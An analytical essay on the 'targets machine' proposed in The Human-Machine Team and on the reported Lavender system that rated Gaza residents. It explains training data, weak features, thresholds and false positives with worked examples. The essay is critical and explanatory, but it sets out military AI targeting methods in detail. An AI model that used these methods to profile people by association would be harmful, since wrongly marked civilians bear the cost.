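# The data features proposed for identifying targets in The Human-Machine Team by Brigadier General Y.S.

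## The book, its author and the problem it addresses

*The Human-Machine Team* (2021) is a book about artificial intelligence and national security by a then-serving Israeli intelligence officer, who signed it "Brigadier General Y.S." In the third chapter, the author sketches a "targets machine", a machine-learning system that suggests new military targets from many kinds of data. His examples of facts it might use include sharing a WhatsApp group with a member of Hezbollah, the armed Lebanese movement. The passage is mainly about finding hidden rocket launchers. In April 2024, journalists reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to rate individual people in Gaza. Because of that report, much of the coverage since then has treated the passage as a guide to rating people, but a claim about finding launchers need not hold for rating people.

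### The author and the book's reception

Y.S. wrote the book during a year of study at the National Defense University in Washington, a Pentagon-funded institution that trains security officials from around the world. Dwoskin (2024), in *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, dates that year to 2019. Y.S. took command of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, in February 2021, and the book came out in English the same year. He wrote it for leaders, senior officers and managers, not for engineers. Most of it concerns how security organisations should rebuild themselves around AI, including how they store data, connect secret networks to open ones and buy from private companies. The targets machine takes up only a few pages.

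The first notable press article on the book was by the Israeli journalist Amos Harel, in the newspaper Haaretz in October 2021. In *Top Israeli intel officer goes where no one's gone before*, Harel (2021) found it hard to recall another senior officer on active service who had published a book on the working methods of his own field, let alone one for sale on Amazon. Harel called the author "Brig. Gen. Y." and gave his post but not his name. He thought Y. had written for lay readers without giving away the details of intelligence work.

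Harel wrote at length about the parts of the book that deal with individuals. In the preface, the author imagines alarms that might have stopped the gunman who killed eleven people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018. Harel remarked that Israel was already using similar methods in the Palestinian territories after the stabbing attacks of autumn 2015. In April 2022, *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection*, by the Israeli intelligence scholar Siman-Tov (2022), reported the Unit 8200 commander's view of what machines can and cannot do in almost the same words as the book, but did not mention the book.

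On 3 April 2024, Abraham (2024) opened his investigation, *'Lavender'*, with the book. He confirmed that its author was the current commander of Unit 8200 and reported that a machine of the kind it describes "actually exists". Two days later the British newspaper The Guardian named the commander as Yossi Sariel. According to The Jerusalem Post, the book had left a digital trail to a Google account in his name. Until then Israel had barred its journalists from printing the name, as Misbar's *Investigative journalists not Arab hackers exposed the commander of Israel's intelligence unit* (2024) recounts, and the army called the disclosure a "mistake". Sariel announced his resignation that September. In his letter, quoted in The Times of Israel's *'I did not fulfill my mission'*, he gave his unit's failure before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 as the reason, not the book.

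The text that circulates online is an unauthorised repost that still contains the editors' queries, such as "city?" where a footnote lacks a place of publication and "What does this mean?" beside another note. Quotations from it may differ from the edition on sale.

### Hidden launchers and the human bottleneck

The third chapter, "Deep Defense", starts from wars that Israel did not clearly win. Y.S. cites the Winograd Commission, the official Israeli inquiry into the 2006 war against Hezbollah, which concluded that the army had missed a chance of decisive victory. He adds that fifteen years of operations in Gaza had also ended without definite results. Hezbollah fired more than 4,000 rockets into Israel over the 33 days of the 2006 war. By the time Y.S. was writing, Hezbollah had more than 100,000, some of them guided, and planned to fire thousands a day in the next war. It keeps the launchers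 among homes in cities and villages, which makes them hard to find and hard to attack without killing the people who live nearby.

Y.S. reasons that an enemy will want to stop fighting if every day of the war leaves it worse off than the day before, and that to achieve this an army needs a large, steady supply of new targets. Armies have usually drawn up most of their targets before a war begins. He estimates that preparing 80,000 targets would take thousands of investigators years of work. A few weeks or months after they identified a target, nobody could be sure it was still there, and many targets would have moved or changed once fighting started. He does not think a larger staff would solve the problem during the war either. People, he writes, are a bottleneck "for both locating the new targets and decision-making to approve the targets". He also identifies bottlenecks in processing the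 data and in getting intelligence to the units that fire.

Approval was slow because each target had to pass several checks. Under the older routine Dwoskin describes for Unit 8200's "target bank", its standing list of places and people to strike, analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer also had to validate each target under international law before it entered the bank. Y.S is referring to this kind of work when he calls approval a bottleneck. A machine that finds launchers faster does not by itself shorten a lawyer's review, and may lengthen the queue of targets awaiting it.

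The author wants the machine to provide what he calls "targets in context", meaning the right target at the right time, with the least possible harm to civilians. He asks the reader to imagine having 80,000 relevant targets before the war and 1,500 new ones every day during it, and always knowing whether enemy fighters are at each site and whether an attack is possible without harming civilians. These numbers are hypothetical, and he reports no trial in which any system reached them.

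In this passage a target is a launcher. The people mentioned are its crew, who may or may not be present, and the neighbours whom the attack should spare. Dwoskin, by contrast, summarises the book as a plan for target banks holding the "names, locations and behaviour patterns of thousands of suspects". That description fits a separate case study in the same chapter, about spotting lone attackers before they act, better than it fits the figures of 80,000 and 1,500. Abraham quotes the bottleneck sentence accurately, but he places it directly before his account of a system that marked people, so a reader who has seen only his article could easily think the sentence is also about people.

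The military premise that striking more targets more quickly will end a war is also open to doubt. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, notes that advocates of air power were already trying in the 1920s to show how bombing an enemy's industry could defeat it. Later assessments of the bombing of Germany in the Second World War indicate that it would not have succeeded without the ground campaign. This comparison weakens Y.S.'s claim about victory more than his claim about defence, because destroying a launcher before it fires leaves Hezbollah with one fewer, whether or not it then sues for peace.

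### Who does what in the team

The "team" of the title is an American idea. In his notes, Y.S traces it to a 2016 White House report on the future of AI and two 2018 business books. He credits his university adviser, James Keagle, with suggesting that he organise the book around it. The US defence department had also adopted the idea. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), a critical study of American military research funding, describes it as self-reinforcing, because a machine needs some autonomy before it can be a teammate, and the language of teamwork then makes it easier to justify automating weapons further.

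Y.S. divides the work between people and machines by ability. A machine can use large amounts of data to produce information better than people can. People must supply the understanding of context, feelings, ethics and "out of the box" thinking that it lacks. In chapter 2 he compares the partnership to *havruta*, the Jewish practice of studying texts with a partner, and retells a Talmudic story about Rabbi Yohanan, whose study partner, Reish Lakish, used to answer every new idea with 24 reasons why it was wrong. After Reish Lakish died, a brilliant student took his place and offered 24 reasons why each idea was right, and Rabbi Yohanan despaired because nothing new came of it.

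This is a demanding standard for approving targets. In the story's terms, an officer who always agrees with the machine is the second kind of partner. In "Deep Defense", Y.S. says that the team "helps monitor ethical issues" and that its decisions are "mutual decisions" and not "machine decisions", but he does not describe how a person would object or what would happen next.

A rate of 1,500 new targets a day is about one a minute, round the clock. If a hundred officers shared the work in twelve-hour shifts, each would review 15 targets and have about 48 minutes for each. Ten officers would have less than five minutes per target. Human review could therefore be feasible or a formality, depending on how many reviewers there are and how long a proper review takes, and the chapter gives neither figure. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) states the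 general condition that the human in such a team has to act as the moral agent, and that the division of tasks must not leave that person with an impossible job.

At the end of chapter 4, Brigadier General Y.S. asks, "Are we going to take human lives based on AI?" He then asks whether an army should attack a site with people in it just because machine learning has picked the time and place. The chapter ends without an answer to either question.

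### How a model learns what to look for

A targets machine uses machine learning. Like an ordinary spam filter, it learns from examples how to recognise something, instead of following rules that a person wrote.

Suppose an email company collects 1,000 messages that its users marked as spam and 1,000 that they kept. These messages are the **training data**, the known examples from which a model learns which features are associated with what it is built to detect. A **feature** is a recorded fact that the model uses as input. One feature might be that a message contains the word "prize", and another might be that the sender is not in the recipient's address book. The second is **metadata**, which is data about a communication (who, when, where, with whom) rather than its content, so a filter can use it without analysing the message's text.

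Now suppose "prize" appears in 300 of the spam messages and 10 of the others, making it 30 times as common in spam. Unknown senders account for 900 of the spam messages and 200 of the others, so they are 4.5 times as common in spam. If the two features occur independently, a message with both is 30 × 4.5 = 135 times as common among spam as among wanted mail. Where spam and wanted mail arrive in equal numbers, the odds that this message is spam are 135 to 1, a probability of a little over 99 per cent. That figure is its **rating**, a model's numerical measure of how closely something resembles the known examples. Real filters use many more features and often other formulas, but they also combine clues that are weak evidence on their own.

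Someone has to choose a **threshold**, the rating above which the filter treats a message as spam. For example, the first email from a new colleague comes from an unknown sender and does not mention prizes. By the same calculation, counting the absence of "prize" as slight evidence that the message is not spam, its rating is about 76 per cent. It would arrive if the threshold were 90 per cent, but at 70 per cent it would go into the spam folder as a **false positive**, something the system has marked wrongly. In a system that rates people, a false positive is a person who has been wrongly marked. Lowering the threshold catches more spam but also more colleagues' emails. The calculation does not determine where to set it, because that depends on whether it is worse to let spam through or to block a genuine message.

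In chapter 5, Y.S. describes much the same method for detecting computer viruses. The training data are past viruses, and he recommends combining a few strong features with many varied ones, then checking the model against a "control group" of viruses already known to be dangerous. Such a model learns what its examples have in common, and some of that may have little to do with what makes a virus dangerous. In the same way, the new colleague writes from an unknown address, as most spammers do, but has nothing else in common with them.

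## From communications and social data to predicted targets

The targets machine is the first of three case studies in "Deep Defense". Y.S. divides the work into seven steps: gathering data, preparing it, choosing a model, training, evaluating, tuning and predicting. Most machine-learning projects follow roughly the same steps, but his version differs in the data he wants, the features he proposes and what the machine is supposed to find.

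### Gathering and preparing the data

Y.S. writes that the machine needs data about the battlefield and the population, and he lists images, cellular data, social media connections and the contacts in people's phones. The more data there is, and the more varied, the better. The list is not limited to data about suspects. A few pages earlier, he presents Google as a model for intelligence work because it aims to know everything about everyone and has never asked him to prioritize one population group over another. Broad collection also has a technical purpose, since a model can learn what is unusual about streets that hide launchers only if it also has data on streets that do not.

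He compares the targets machine to Facebook's system for suggesting friends. Facebook uses friendships already on record to find similar pairs of people, and the targets machine would use known launchers to find similar sites. The comparison describes the mechanics fairly, but Facebook soon learns how good its guesses are because users accept or ignore each suggestion, and a bad guess does no harm. An army that bombs a house may never find out whether there was a launcher inside.

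Preparing the data means storing it where the machine can access it and linking the pieces. A photograph of a shed, a record of the phones near it and a name in somebody's contact list are no use together until they are linked to the same place. Y.S. considers this preparation harder than the "science" in data science and blames it for many failed projects. He also warns that even when 80 per cent of the data is linked, all of it may be worthless without the other 20 per cent.

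### Strong and weak features

Y.S. describes two designs for the model. One uses a few strong features from classified data, which connect particular pieces of information to particular places on the map. He gives no example, but an intercepted call in which a crew gives its launcher's location would presumably count. The other uses hundreds or even thousands of small features and gets its power from their number and variety. He thinks the best model would combine the two. He says analysts can build it, and a machine can build at least part of it.

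Y.S.'s examples of small features are being in a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, getting a new cellphone every few months, and changing address frequently.

The WhatsApp feature records that two phone numbers are in the same group. This metadata does not show what either person wrote or whether they have met. Residents of a building, parents of a school class and members of a football club have such groups, and someone else may have added them. If one Hezbollah member is in a village group of 200 people, the other 199 have the feature. The feature also depends on an earlier judgement about who belongs to Hezbollah, and Y.S. does not say whether he means only fighters or also people who work for its political party or clinics. Judging a person by this feature would be **profiling by association**, which means judging someone by their links to others rather than by what they have done.

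Changing phones often is at least something a person does. A fighter may change phones because he fears interception, but so may a journalist or a woman hiding from a violent husband. Other people break their phones, buy cheap second-hand ones or pass them round the family. The record may not show which of these happened, since a new handset, a new number and a new owner can look alike in the data.

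A change of address can be detected when someone registers a new home or when their phone starts being in a different place at night. Students, seasonal workers and tenants on short leases move often. In wartime the feature could lose most of its value, because whole neighbourhoods flee at once and moving no longer distinguishes a fighter from anyone else.

A weak clue can have many innocent explanations and still be useful if it is more common among the people or places an army is looking for. The model needs examples to learn how much more common it is. Y.S. proposes a "control group" of targets "that we know for certain already exist", by which he means a set of known launchers, not the untreated group in an experiment. He does not mention examples of places that certainly have no launcher. Without them the model cannot learn which features are rare elsewhere, just as the spam filter needed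 wanted messages as well as spam. Known launchers are also the ones that older methods could find, so a model trained on them may keep missing the kinds those methods missed.

### From people to places

All three small features describe people, but the case study is about finding places. Y.S. says the machine answers questions about the enemy's "hiding places", and he ends with the machine suggesting new sites in Lebanon where rocket launchers may be hidden. It should also work out whether each site is manned.

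Y.S. does not explain how a fact about a person becomes a clue to a place. The most likely link is through addresses and phone locations. Suppose three men who keep changing their phones, and who share a group with a known Hezbollah member, spend several nights at a farm building that none of them owns. The model can then treat those facts about the men as features of the building and combine them with what the images show, such as new greenery with no apparent reason to be there, an example Y.S. gives earlier in the chapter. It then rates the building and does not need to rate the men.

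Determining whether a site is manned moves the analysis closer to individuals, because the machine has to track the crew, or at least their phones. Y.S. does not say whether a crew's presence should count for or against an attack.

In chapter 7, Y.S. writes that an army targeting an enemy first marks the location and then turns to the people there, "in this exact order". To prevent terrorist attacks, it often starts with a person and then tries to locate him. This passage is the best evidence in the book that Y.S. did not intend the targets machine to rate individuals, but it is weaker evidence about how others might use the idea. Without the final step from the men to the building, the same data and features can produce a list of people, and the system in Abraham's report marked people.

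### Training, evaluation, tuning and prediction

In training, the model processes the data repeatedly while its builders correct it. Y.S. compares this to a runner practising a new style. Training might reveal, for instance, that the model makes mistakes because it gives patterns in pictures too much priority.

Y.S. admits that war is a bad subject for machine learning, which needs thousands of past cases. Each war is a singular event, and the enemy will try to mislead the machine. He answers that the data is not singular even if the war is, so the model should draw on the data and not on the characteristics of previous wars. This is plausible for things that change slowly, such as the shape of a launcher or the kind of building that can hold one. It is less convincing for phone use, which fighters can change as soon as they suspect surveillance. In chapter 4 he returns to the problem and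 leaves it as a question: "Is there a way to use AI in a singular event?"

Evaluation means testing the model on data it did not see in training. Y.S. writes that the results never fit completely and that "usually a 70% or 80% match is good enough". The builders then tune the model. Engineers usually reserve the word "hyperparameters" for settings they choose themselves, such as how complicated the model may be, while the model works out the weight of each feature in training. Y.S. uses the word more loosely, to include giving a feature more priority if the evaluation shows it to be stronger than the rest. Once the builders have adjusted the model to suit the test data, a good result on that data no longer shows how well the model will do on new cases. They would need to test it again on fresh data, which Y.S. does not mention.

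The last step is prediction, in which the machine suggests new targets. Y.S. takes his definition from the business book *Prediction Machines*, where prediction is the process of filling in missing information. He writes that prediction in this sense is mainly about the past and the present. For example, if the machine predicts that a launcher is in a shed, the prediction is already right or wrong, and someone who could get into the shed could check.

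### Where the book does profile individuals

In an example from the preface, Y.S. imagines a red light that warns a synagogue of a gunman's unfamiliar cellphone, then a camera that recognises the man's face in the car park. The camera alerts the police because he had blamed Jews for helping migrants some months before and had a licence to carry firearms. His final social media post triggers another alarm. Apart from the phone, these clues concern what the man himself said and did, so they are not profiling by association. But Y.S. selected all the clues after the attack, and he does not estimate how many other Americans had a gun licence and had written similar things. He also says the congregation was celebrating a baby-naming that morning, when one would expect visitors with unfamiliar phones.

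A query later in the book also picks out individuals. Y.S. wants analysts to be able to search for a person who spoke to someone in Iran, lives 100 metres from a suspicious place, was seen driving north in the past hour and did not sleep at home last night. The system would have to combine phone records, addresses, road sightings and some record of where people spend the night. The query returns everyone who meets all the conditions rather than a rating, so an analyst can see exactly why each person is listed. It is much harder to see why someone received a rating built from hundreds of small features.

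Y.S. proposes turning analysts' questions into features. If an analyst has looked for people who are usually asleep at 11 p.m. but in the past month were awake between one and four in the morning, both the question and the answer can go into the model. So can the names that come up when someone searches for suspects who spent two nights away from home and talked about buying weapons. Intelligence organisations ask hundreds of thousands of questions a month, so this would supply many features. Some would be poor, because a new baby or a night shift also keeps people awake at those hours, and during Ramadan many Muslims get up before dawn to eat. The model could also count suspicion as evidence, since a man whose name has come up in five searches has five new features, even if all five searches picked up the same fact about him.

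The fullest example is the second case study, on people who attack alone. Y.S. recalls October 2015, when Israelis went "from funeral to funeral" and the intelligence agencies had no adequate response. An attacker might use a kitchen knife or the family car, and sometimes did not know the day before that he would attack. Y.S. concludes that anyone could be an attacker and that nobody can check everyone all the time. In his procedure, people first set the limits and supply characteristics of past attackers. People and machines then work out the characteristics of potential attackers together, the machine identifies specific suspects, and people check the suspects and decide how to act. He does not specify any of the characteristics.

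Y.S. says that Israel has used this machine, which he does not say of the targets machine. He credits it with helping to prevent "tens of lone-wolf terror attacks every month". Managementboek's *Y.S*, a bookseller's author page, says that he won the Israel Defense Prize for an AI-based anti-terrorism project, but does not identify the project. The claim about prevented attacks is hard to assess because some of the people the authorities stopped might never have carried one out. Finding a launcher does not raise this problem, since the launcher already exists. Y.S. does not report how many suspects the machine identified or how many of them were harmless.

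The third case study, a "smart border", again starts with a place. Cameras, drones and equipment that registers mobile phones monitor one stretch of land, and the machine reports anything unusual there.

The book discusses privacy only briefly. The introduction calls the reach of data companies a challenge to freedom and human rights, and chapter 6 warns that AI without laws and ethics could undermine freedom. Y.S. sees a particular danger that China and Russia will agree to common rules and then ignore them. Yet he also advises the United States to learn from China's data strategy, which he describes as taking advantage of lower barriers to collecting data. He gives even less attention to error. One footnote refers readers to *Prediction Machines* for "quality risks" and "training data risks", but he never discusses what should happen to a person wrongly marked by a machine.

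### How weak features add up

An invented example shows what could happen if a model used features like these to rate people, which is not what the targets machine is for. In a population of 1,000,000, 10,000 people are members of an armed group. The **base rate**, the group's share of the population, is 1 per cent.

Suppose that a population of one million includes 10,000 members, and that 60 per cent of members and 6 per cent of non-members share a messaging group with a known member. The feature is ten times as common among members, but 59,400 non-members have it, compared with 6,000 members. Only about 9 per cent of the people who have it are members.

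The next feature is frequent changes of phone, which 30 per cent of members and 10 per cent of others make. If, within each population, people who share a messaging group are as likely as the rest to change phones frequently, then 1,800 members and 5,940 others have both features. Members' share of the people selected rises to 23 per cent.

Finally, suppose the model also has a feature, taken from other people's contact lists, which shows that someone's number keeps changing. This feature picks out exactly the same people as the phone feature, so it adds no information and the true figure remains 23 per cent. A model that treats the two features as independent will triple the odds again and give 48 per cent.

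| Features a person has | Members | Others | True share of members | Model's figure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared group | 6,000 | 59,400 | 9% | 9% |
| Shared group, new phones | 1,800 | 5,940 | 23% | 23% |
| Shared group, new phones, changing number | 1,800 | 5,940 | 23% | 48% |

Y.S. is right that using many varied features can make up for the weakness of each one. If 30 per cent of members and 10 per cent of others have each of 100 independent features, a model that marks anyone with at least 20 of them will mark about 9,900 of the 10,000 members and only about 2,000 other people. That result depends on the features being independent, and facts about people's lives seldom are. Someone who is young, poor or displaced by fighting is likely to move often, change phones often and join many messaging groups, all for the same reason. Engineers can reduce the problem with models that allow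 for overlap between features, if they have enough reliable examples to measure it. Y.S. advises giving the machine as many features as possible and does not mention overlap.

### What a "70% or 80% match" could mean

Y.S. does not define "match", which could mean very different things. It could be the share of all cases that the model gets right. In the invented population, a model that marked nobody would be right for 99 per cent of people and would easily reach 80 per cent. "Match" could also mean **precision**, the share of marked people who were marked correctly. An 80 per cent match would then mean that one in five marked people was a false positive.

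Another natural reading is that the model marks 80 per cent of members and leaves 80 per cent of everyone else unmarked. It would then mark 8,000 of the 10,000 members and 198,000 of the 990,000 others, so about 4 per cent of the 206,000 people marked would be members. If both rates were 70 per cent, that share would be just over 2 per cent.

Lone attackers are much rarer than members of an armed group, so a model used to find them would wrongly mark more people for each attacker it correctly marked. If 100 people in the same population were planning an attack, a model that was right about 80 per cent of them and 80 per cent of everyone else would mark 80 planners and 199,980 other people, or about one planner in every 2,500 people marked. The officers who check suspects in the second case study could not check that many people, so the system would need a far better model or a very high threshold.

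The same calculation applies to launchers. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 buildings, 1,000 of which hide a launcher, the model would correctly mark 800 buildings and wrongly mark 19,800. The army could catch some of the errors before firing by photographing the marked buildings with a drone or waiting for a second source, but more photographs of a person would seldom show whether he belonged to Hezbollah.

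## What reporters found about a system that rated people

Lavender, the system that Abraham described in April 2024, marked people rather than launchers. He published his investigation in +972 Magazine, which is online and run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and in its Hebrew partner, Local Call, and shared the material with The Guardian. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked first-hand with AI that generated targets. He does not name them, but identifies some by letter, such as "B.", a senior officer who used Lavender.

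In earlier wars, the officers told him, a "human target" was a senior militant whom the army's rules allowed it to kill at home even with civilians nearby. An officer first had to cross-check evidence that the man was senior in Hamas's military wing, find his address and establish when he was there. The army calls this "incrimination", and it was manageable when the list held a few dozen men. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of the military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. B. said that Israel did not know who the junior members were because it had not routinely tracked them. The army used Lavender to identify them, but killing them at home was a policy decision.

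### From surveillance data to a list

Lavender analysed information on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, which Israel had collected through mass surveillance. Its training data described known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The model learned which features those people shared, looked for the same features in everyone else and gave almost every resident a rating from 1 to 100. Abraham describes the rating as the likelihood that a person is a militant, but his sources do not say whether 80 out of every 100 people rated 80 were militants. A rating can rank people roughly correctly without being a true probability, and selecting everyone above a threshold requires only the ranking.

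Officers repeatedly changed the rating threshold for targets. Four of the six sources said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. B. called this the peak and said that the number depended on "where you set the bar". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. On days when nobody was left above the threshold, officers lowered it and continued to attack. B. said they did this because "We were constantly being pressured" to find more targets.

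About two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind each name. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them came home. An officer who bombed the home because of a wrong rating could therefore kill a whole family. Two of the sources said that the army permitted officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Three said that it used only unguided bombs against these men, to save the more expensive guided ones.

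### A lecture on ranking people

Eight months before the war, an Israeli officer described a machine of this kind to an audience at Tel Aviv University. The officer, known publicly only as "Col. Yoav", headed Unit 8200's data science and AI centre and said the army first used the machine in Gaza in May 2021. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* quotes his summary of the method. The unit began with "original subgroups" and worked out their "close circle" of personal connections, then calculated features, ranked the results, set thresholds and used intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. Slides that Abraham obtained show a model that learns from existing Hamas operatives and rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them.

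This method chooses whom to rank by their association with known militants, so contacts who are not militants also come under suspicion. If 50 known militants have 100 contacts each, with no overlap, the machine ranks 5,000 people. Militants are probably much more common among those 5,000 than in the whole population, so a given model will produce a smaller share of false positives.

Yoav said the new methods had helped produce 200 new targets in ten days, and that such work had at times taken almost a year. The targets included at least two Hamas commanders, one from a missile squad and one from an anti-tank unit.

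Human Rights Watch (2024), in a question-and-answer document on the Israeli army's digital tools, concluded that Yoav's machine was either Lavender or another tool based on the same technology. The second possibility has some support, because Yoav spoke of a close circle and 200 targets, whereas Abraham's sources spoke of 37,000 people and of ratings for nearly everyone.

Human Rights Watch identifies the technique in the lecture as "positive unlabeled learning". The training data contain some people whom the army has labelled as militants and many more without a label, who may or may not be militants. Suppose the army knows 2,000 of the 10,000 militants in a population, or one in five. Among 1,000 people with a certain pattern of phone use, 100 are on the army's list. If the list is a random fifth of all militants, about 500 of those 1,000 people are militants, and the model can estimate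 this without any examples of confirmed civilians. Y.S. does not mention examples of places without launchers, and this technique is one way to train a model without such examples.

A real list is unlikely to be random. If Israel had mostly tracked senior men, as B. said, a model trained on them might learn the habits of commanders and be less reliable for the junior men who made up most of the 37,000.

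### The book in Abraham's account

Abraham writes that the commander of Unit 8200 "advocates for such a system" in *The Human-Machine Team*, and that the features in the book can increase "an individual's rating". In the book, those features help a machine suggest places in Lebanon where launchers may be hidden. Abraham also changes the Hezbollah member in the book's WhatsApp example to "a known militant". This makes the example fit Gaza as well as Lebanon and makes the feature sound more precise than it is, since a Hezbollah member may not be a fighter.

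One of his quotations also joins two sentences that are some way apart in the online text of the book. The first is about how much information people can process, and the second is about how no number of staff can produce enough targets in wartime. Between them, Y.S. discusses the 80,000 targets and the difficulty of confirming whether they are "manned with enemy fighters or unmanned". The quotation therefore omits the clearest sign that the targets are places, since "manned" can describe a launcher but not a person.

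Abraham distinguishes Lavender from an older Israeli system, The Gospel, which marks buildings and other structures. The targets machine resembles The Gospel in its output, but some of its inputs resemble Lavender's because its small features are facts about people. The comparison with Lavender therefore has a basis, but the book's separate case study on lone attackers would have provided a better one, since the machine there picks out individual suspects.

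The published testimony does not say that Lavender used membership of a WhatsApp group. The officers mention patterns of communication, names and phones, but do not list the features. Human Rights Watch says that outsiders cannot fully know which data the tool uses, and that the book only "may provide some insight". Much of the later coverage omits this caution and presents the book's WhatsApp example as a known part of Lavender.

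### Whom Lavender marked wrongly

According to the officers, Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in ways similar to known militants. A man whose brother is in Hamas may call him every week, and a rescue worker in Hamas-governed territory may have to talk to Hamas officials. Lavender also marked people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one.

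Some errors came from the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. They included data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers.

Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 training examples are civil defence workers and the other 800 are fighters. Of the civil defence workers, 180 often ring an emergency control room at night. None of the fighters do this, and only 1 per cent of the general population does. The feature therefore appears in 18 per cent of the training examples, 18 times the rate in the population. The model will treat it as strong evidence that someone is a militant, although none of the fighters has it.

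B. said most of the mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man". The rating might be right about the phone's original owner, but the army would follow the phone to the wrong man's home and bomb him there with his family. Another source said Palestinians changed phones "all the time" during the war. Frequent phone changes are one of the book's three small features, but in those conditions they would do little to distinguish fighters from other people.

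### What "90 percent" measures

Before the army approved general use of the list, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. Abraham reports that the system had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. Since the sample contained only marked people, this figure estimates precision. To learn how many militants Lavender had missed, the staff would also have had to check people it had not marked. If 33,300 of the 37,000 marked people were militants, Lavender's precision would be 90 per cent whether it had found 83 per cent of a force of 40,000 or 56 per cent of a force of 60,000.

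At that precision, 3,700 of the 37,000 would be false positives. If the sample contained 300 people, the usual margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, which gives a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 false positives.

The changing threshold adds more uncertainty than the sample size. Suppose the army took the sample when the list held 20,000 people, then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 more, of whom 70 per cent were militants. The list would include 2,000 false positives from the first group and 5,100 from the second, so about 81 per cent of the people on it would be militants. Abraham does not report what the threshold was when the army took its sample, so the true number of false positives is unknown.

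It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham first describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but later says the other 10 per cent did not belong to its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so if the checkers accepted a civil defence worker as affiliated, they counted as correct someone who was not in the military wing. They may also have missed errors that arose later, when a marked man gave his phone to someone else.

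Some officers defended relying on statistics. B. had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Another source thought that junior militants did not justify an officer's time, and accepted that the army would sometimes attack by mistake. B. may be right about the grieving soldier, but the older procedure required officers to cross-check the evidence rather than rely on one soldier's judgement.

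### The army's denial and the 20-second check

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In its reply to Abraham, it denied that it had a kill list or used AI to incriminate targets, and called its systems "auxiliary tools" for officers. In a fuller answer to The Guardian, which it has published on its website, it denies using any AI system to identify "terrorist operatives" or to predict who is a terrorist.

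The IDF says the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources to give analysts current information on members of armed groups. It says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the further restrictions in the army's directives.

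The IDF adds that the law permits attacks on members of organised armed groups, and that its policy on this did not change during the war. It says it assesses military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, and does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It says the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided, and it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It accuses Hamas of placing fighters and weapons among civilians and using those civilians as human shields. Abraham's sources partly agreed with this accusation, but said the army chose to attack men at home when they were not fighting.

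Both accounts of verification could be true, because the army describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the person was a man, on the assumption that the military wings had no women, and said that it did not take long to recognise a male voice. This check could not detect a civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly marked. Only B. gives the figure of 20 seconds, but Abraham attributes checking only the person's sex to his sources more generally.

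Ten officers working twelve-hour shifts could review all 37,000 people in less than two days at 20 seconds each, but would need about ten months at an hour each. The army does not say how long an independent examination should take.

The army's denial that it predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with the evidence. In his lecture, Yoav described a machine "for finding new terrorists", according to Human Rights Watch. The army might answer that it had stopped using that machine, or that a ranking only suggests people for analysts to investigate. Calling the tool a database does not rule out that it rates people, because a database can hold a rating beside each name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the army gives access to its systems.

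### Reporting since 2024

Reporting in 2025 revealed more about the data supply than about the ratings. That August, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud since 2022. In late 2021, Sariel, who wrote *The Human-Machine Team*, had discussed with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, moving the unit's data there. In September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after a review found evidence supporting parts of the report.

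The unit's arrangement with Microsoft to store recorded calls follows the book's advice on storing data and working with private companies more closely than Lavender follows the book's plan for finding launchers. The arrangement does not show that Lavender used the recordings. Yoav's machine, whether or not it was Lavender, was already in use in 2021, before the unit began storing calls this way.

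Unit 8200 also built a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and trained it on Palestinians' texts and recorded speech. Noon Post, summarising a Guardian report of March 2025, says the model could answer questions such as who had spoken angrily about the army in the Hebron area that week. The model uses the content of conversations, not just metadata. It is closer to the book's proposed search for people who meet an analyst's conditions than to a system that rates everyone.

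*‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, September 2026) introduces the directors' documentary of the same name, based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the film is not fully independent confirmation of them. In *The Real “NAZA”*, O'Donoghue (2026), writing for the media-watch group HonestReporting, accuses the film of misleading editing and unsubstantiated allegations. Her examples include its use of remarks by Israel's president and a claim about International Criminal Court cases, but these two do not concern how Lavender rated people.

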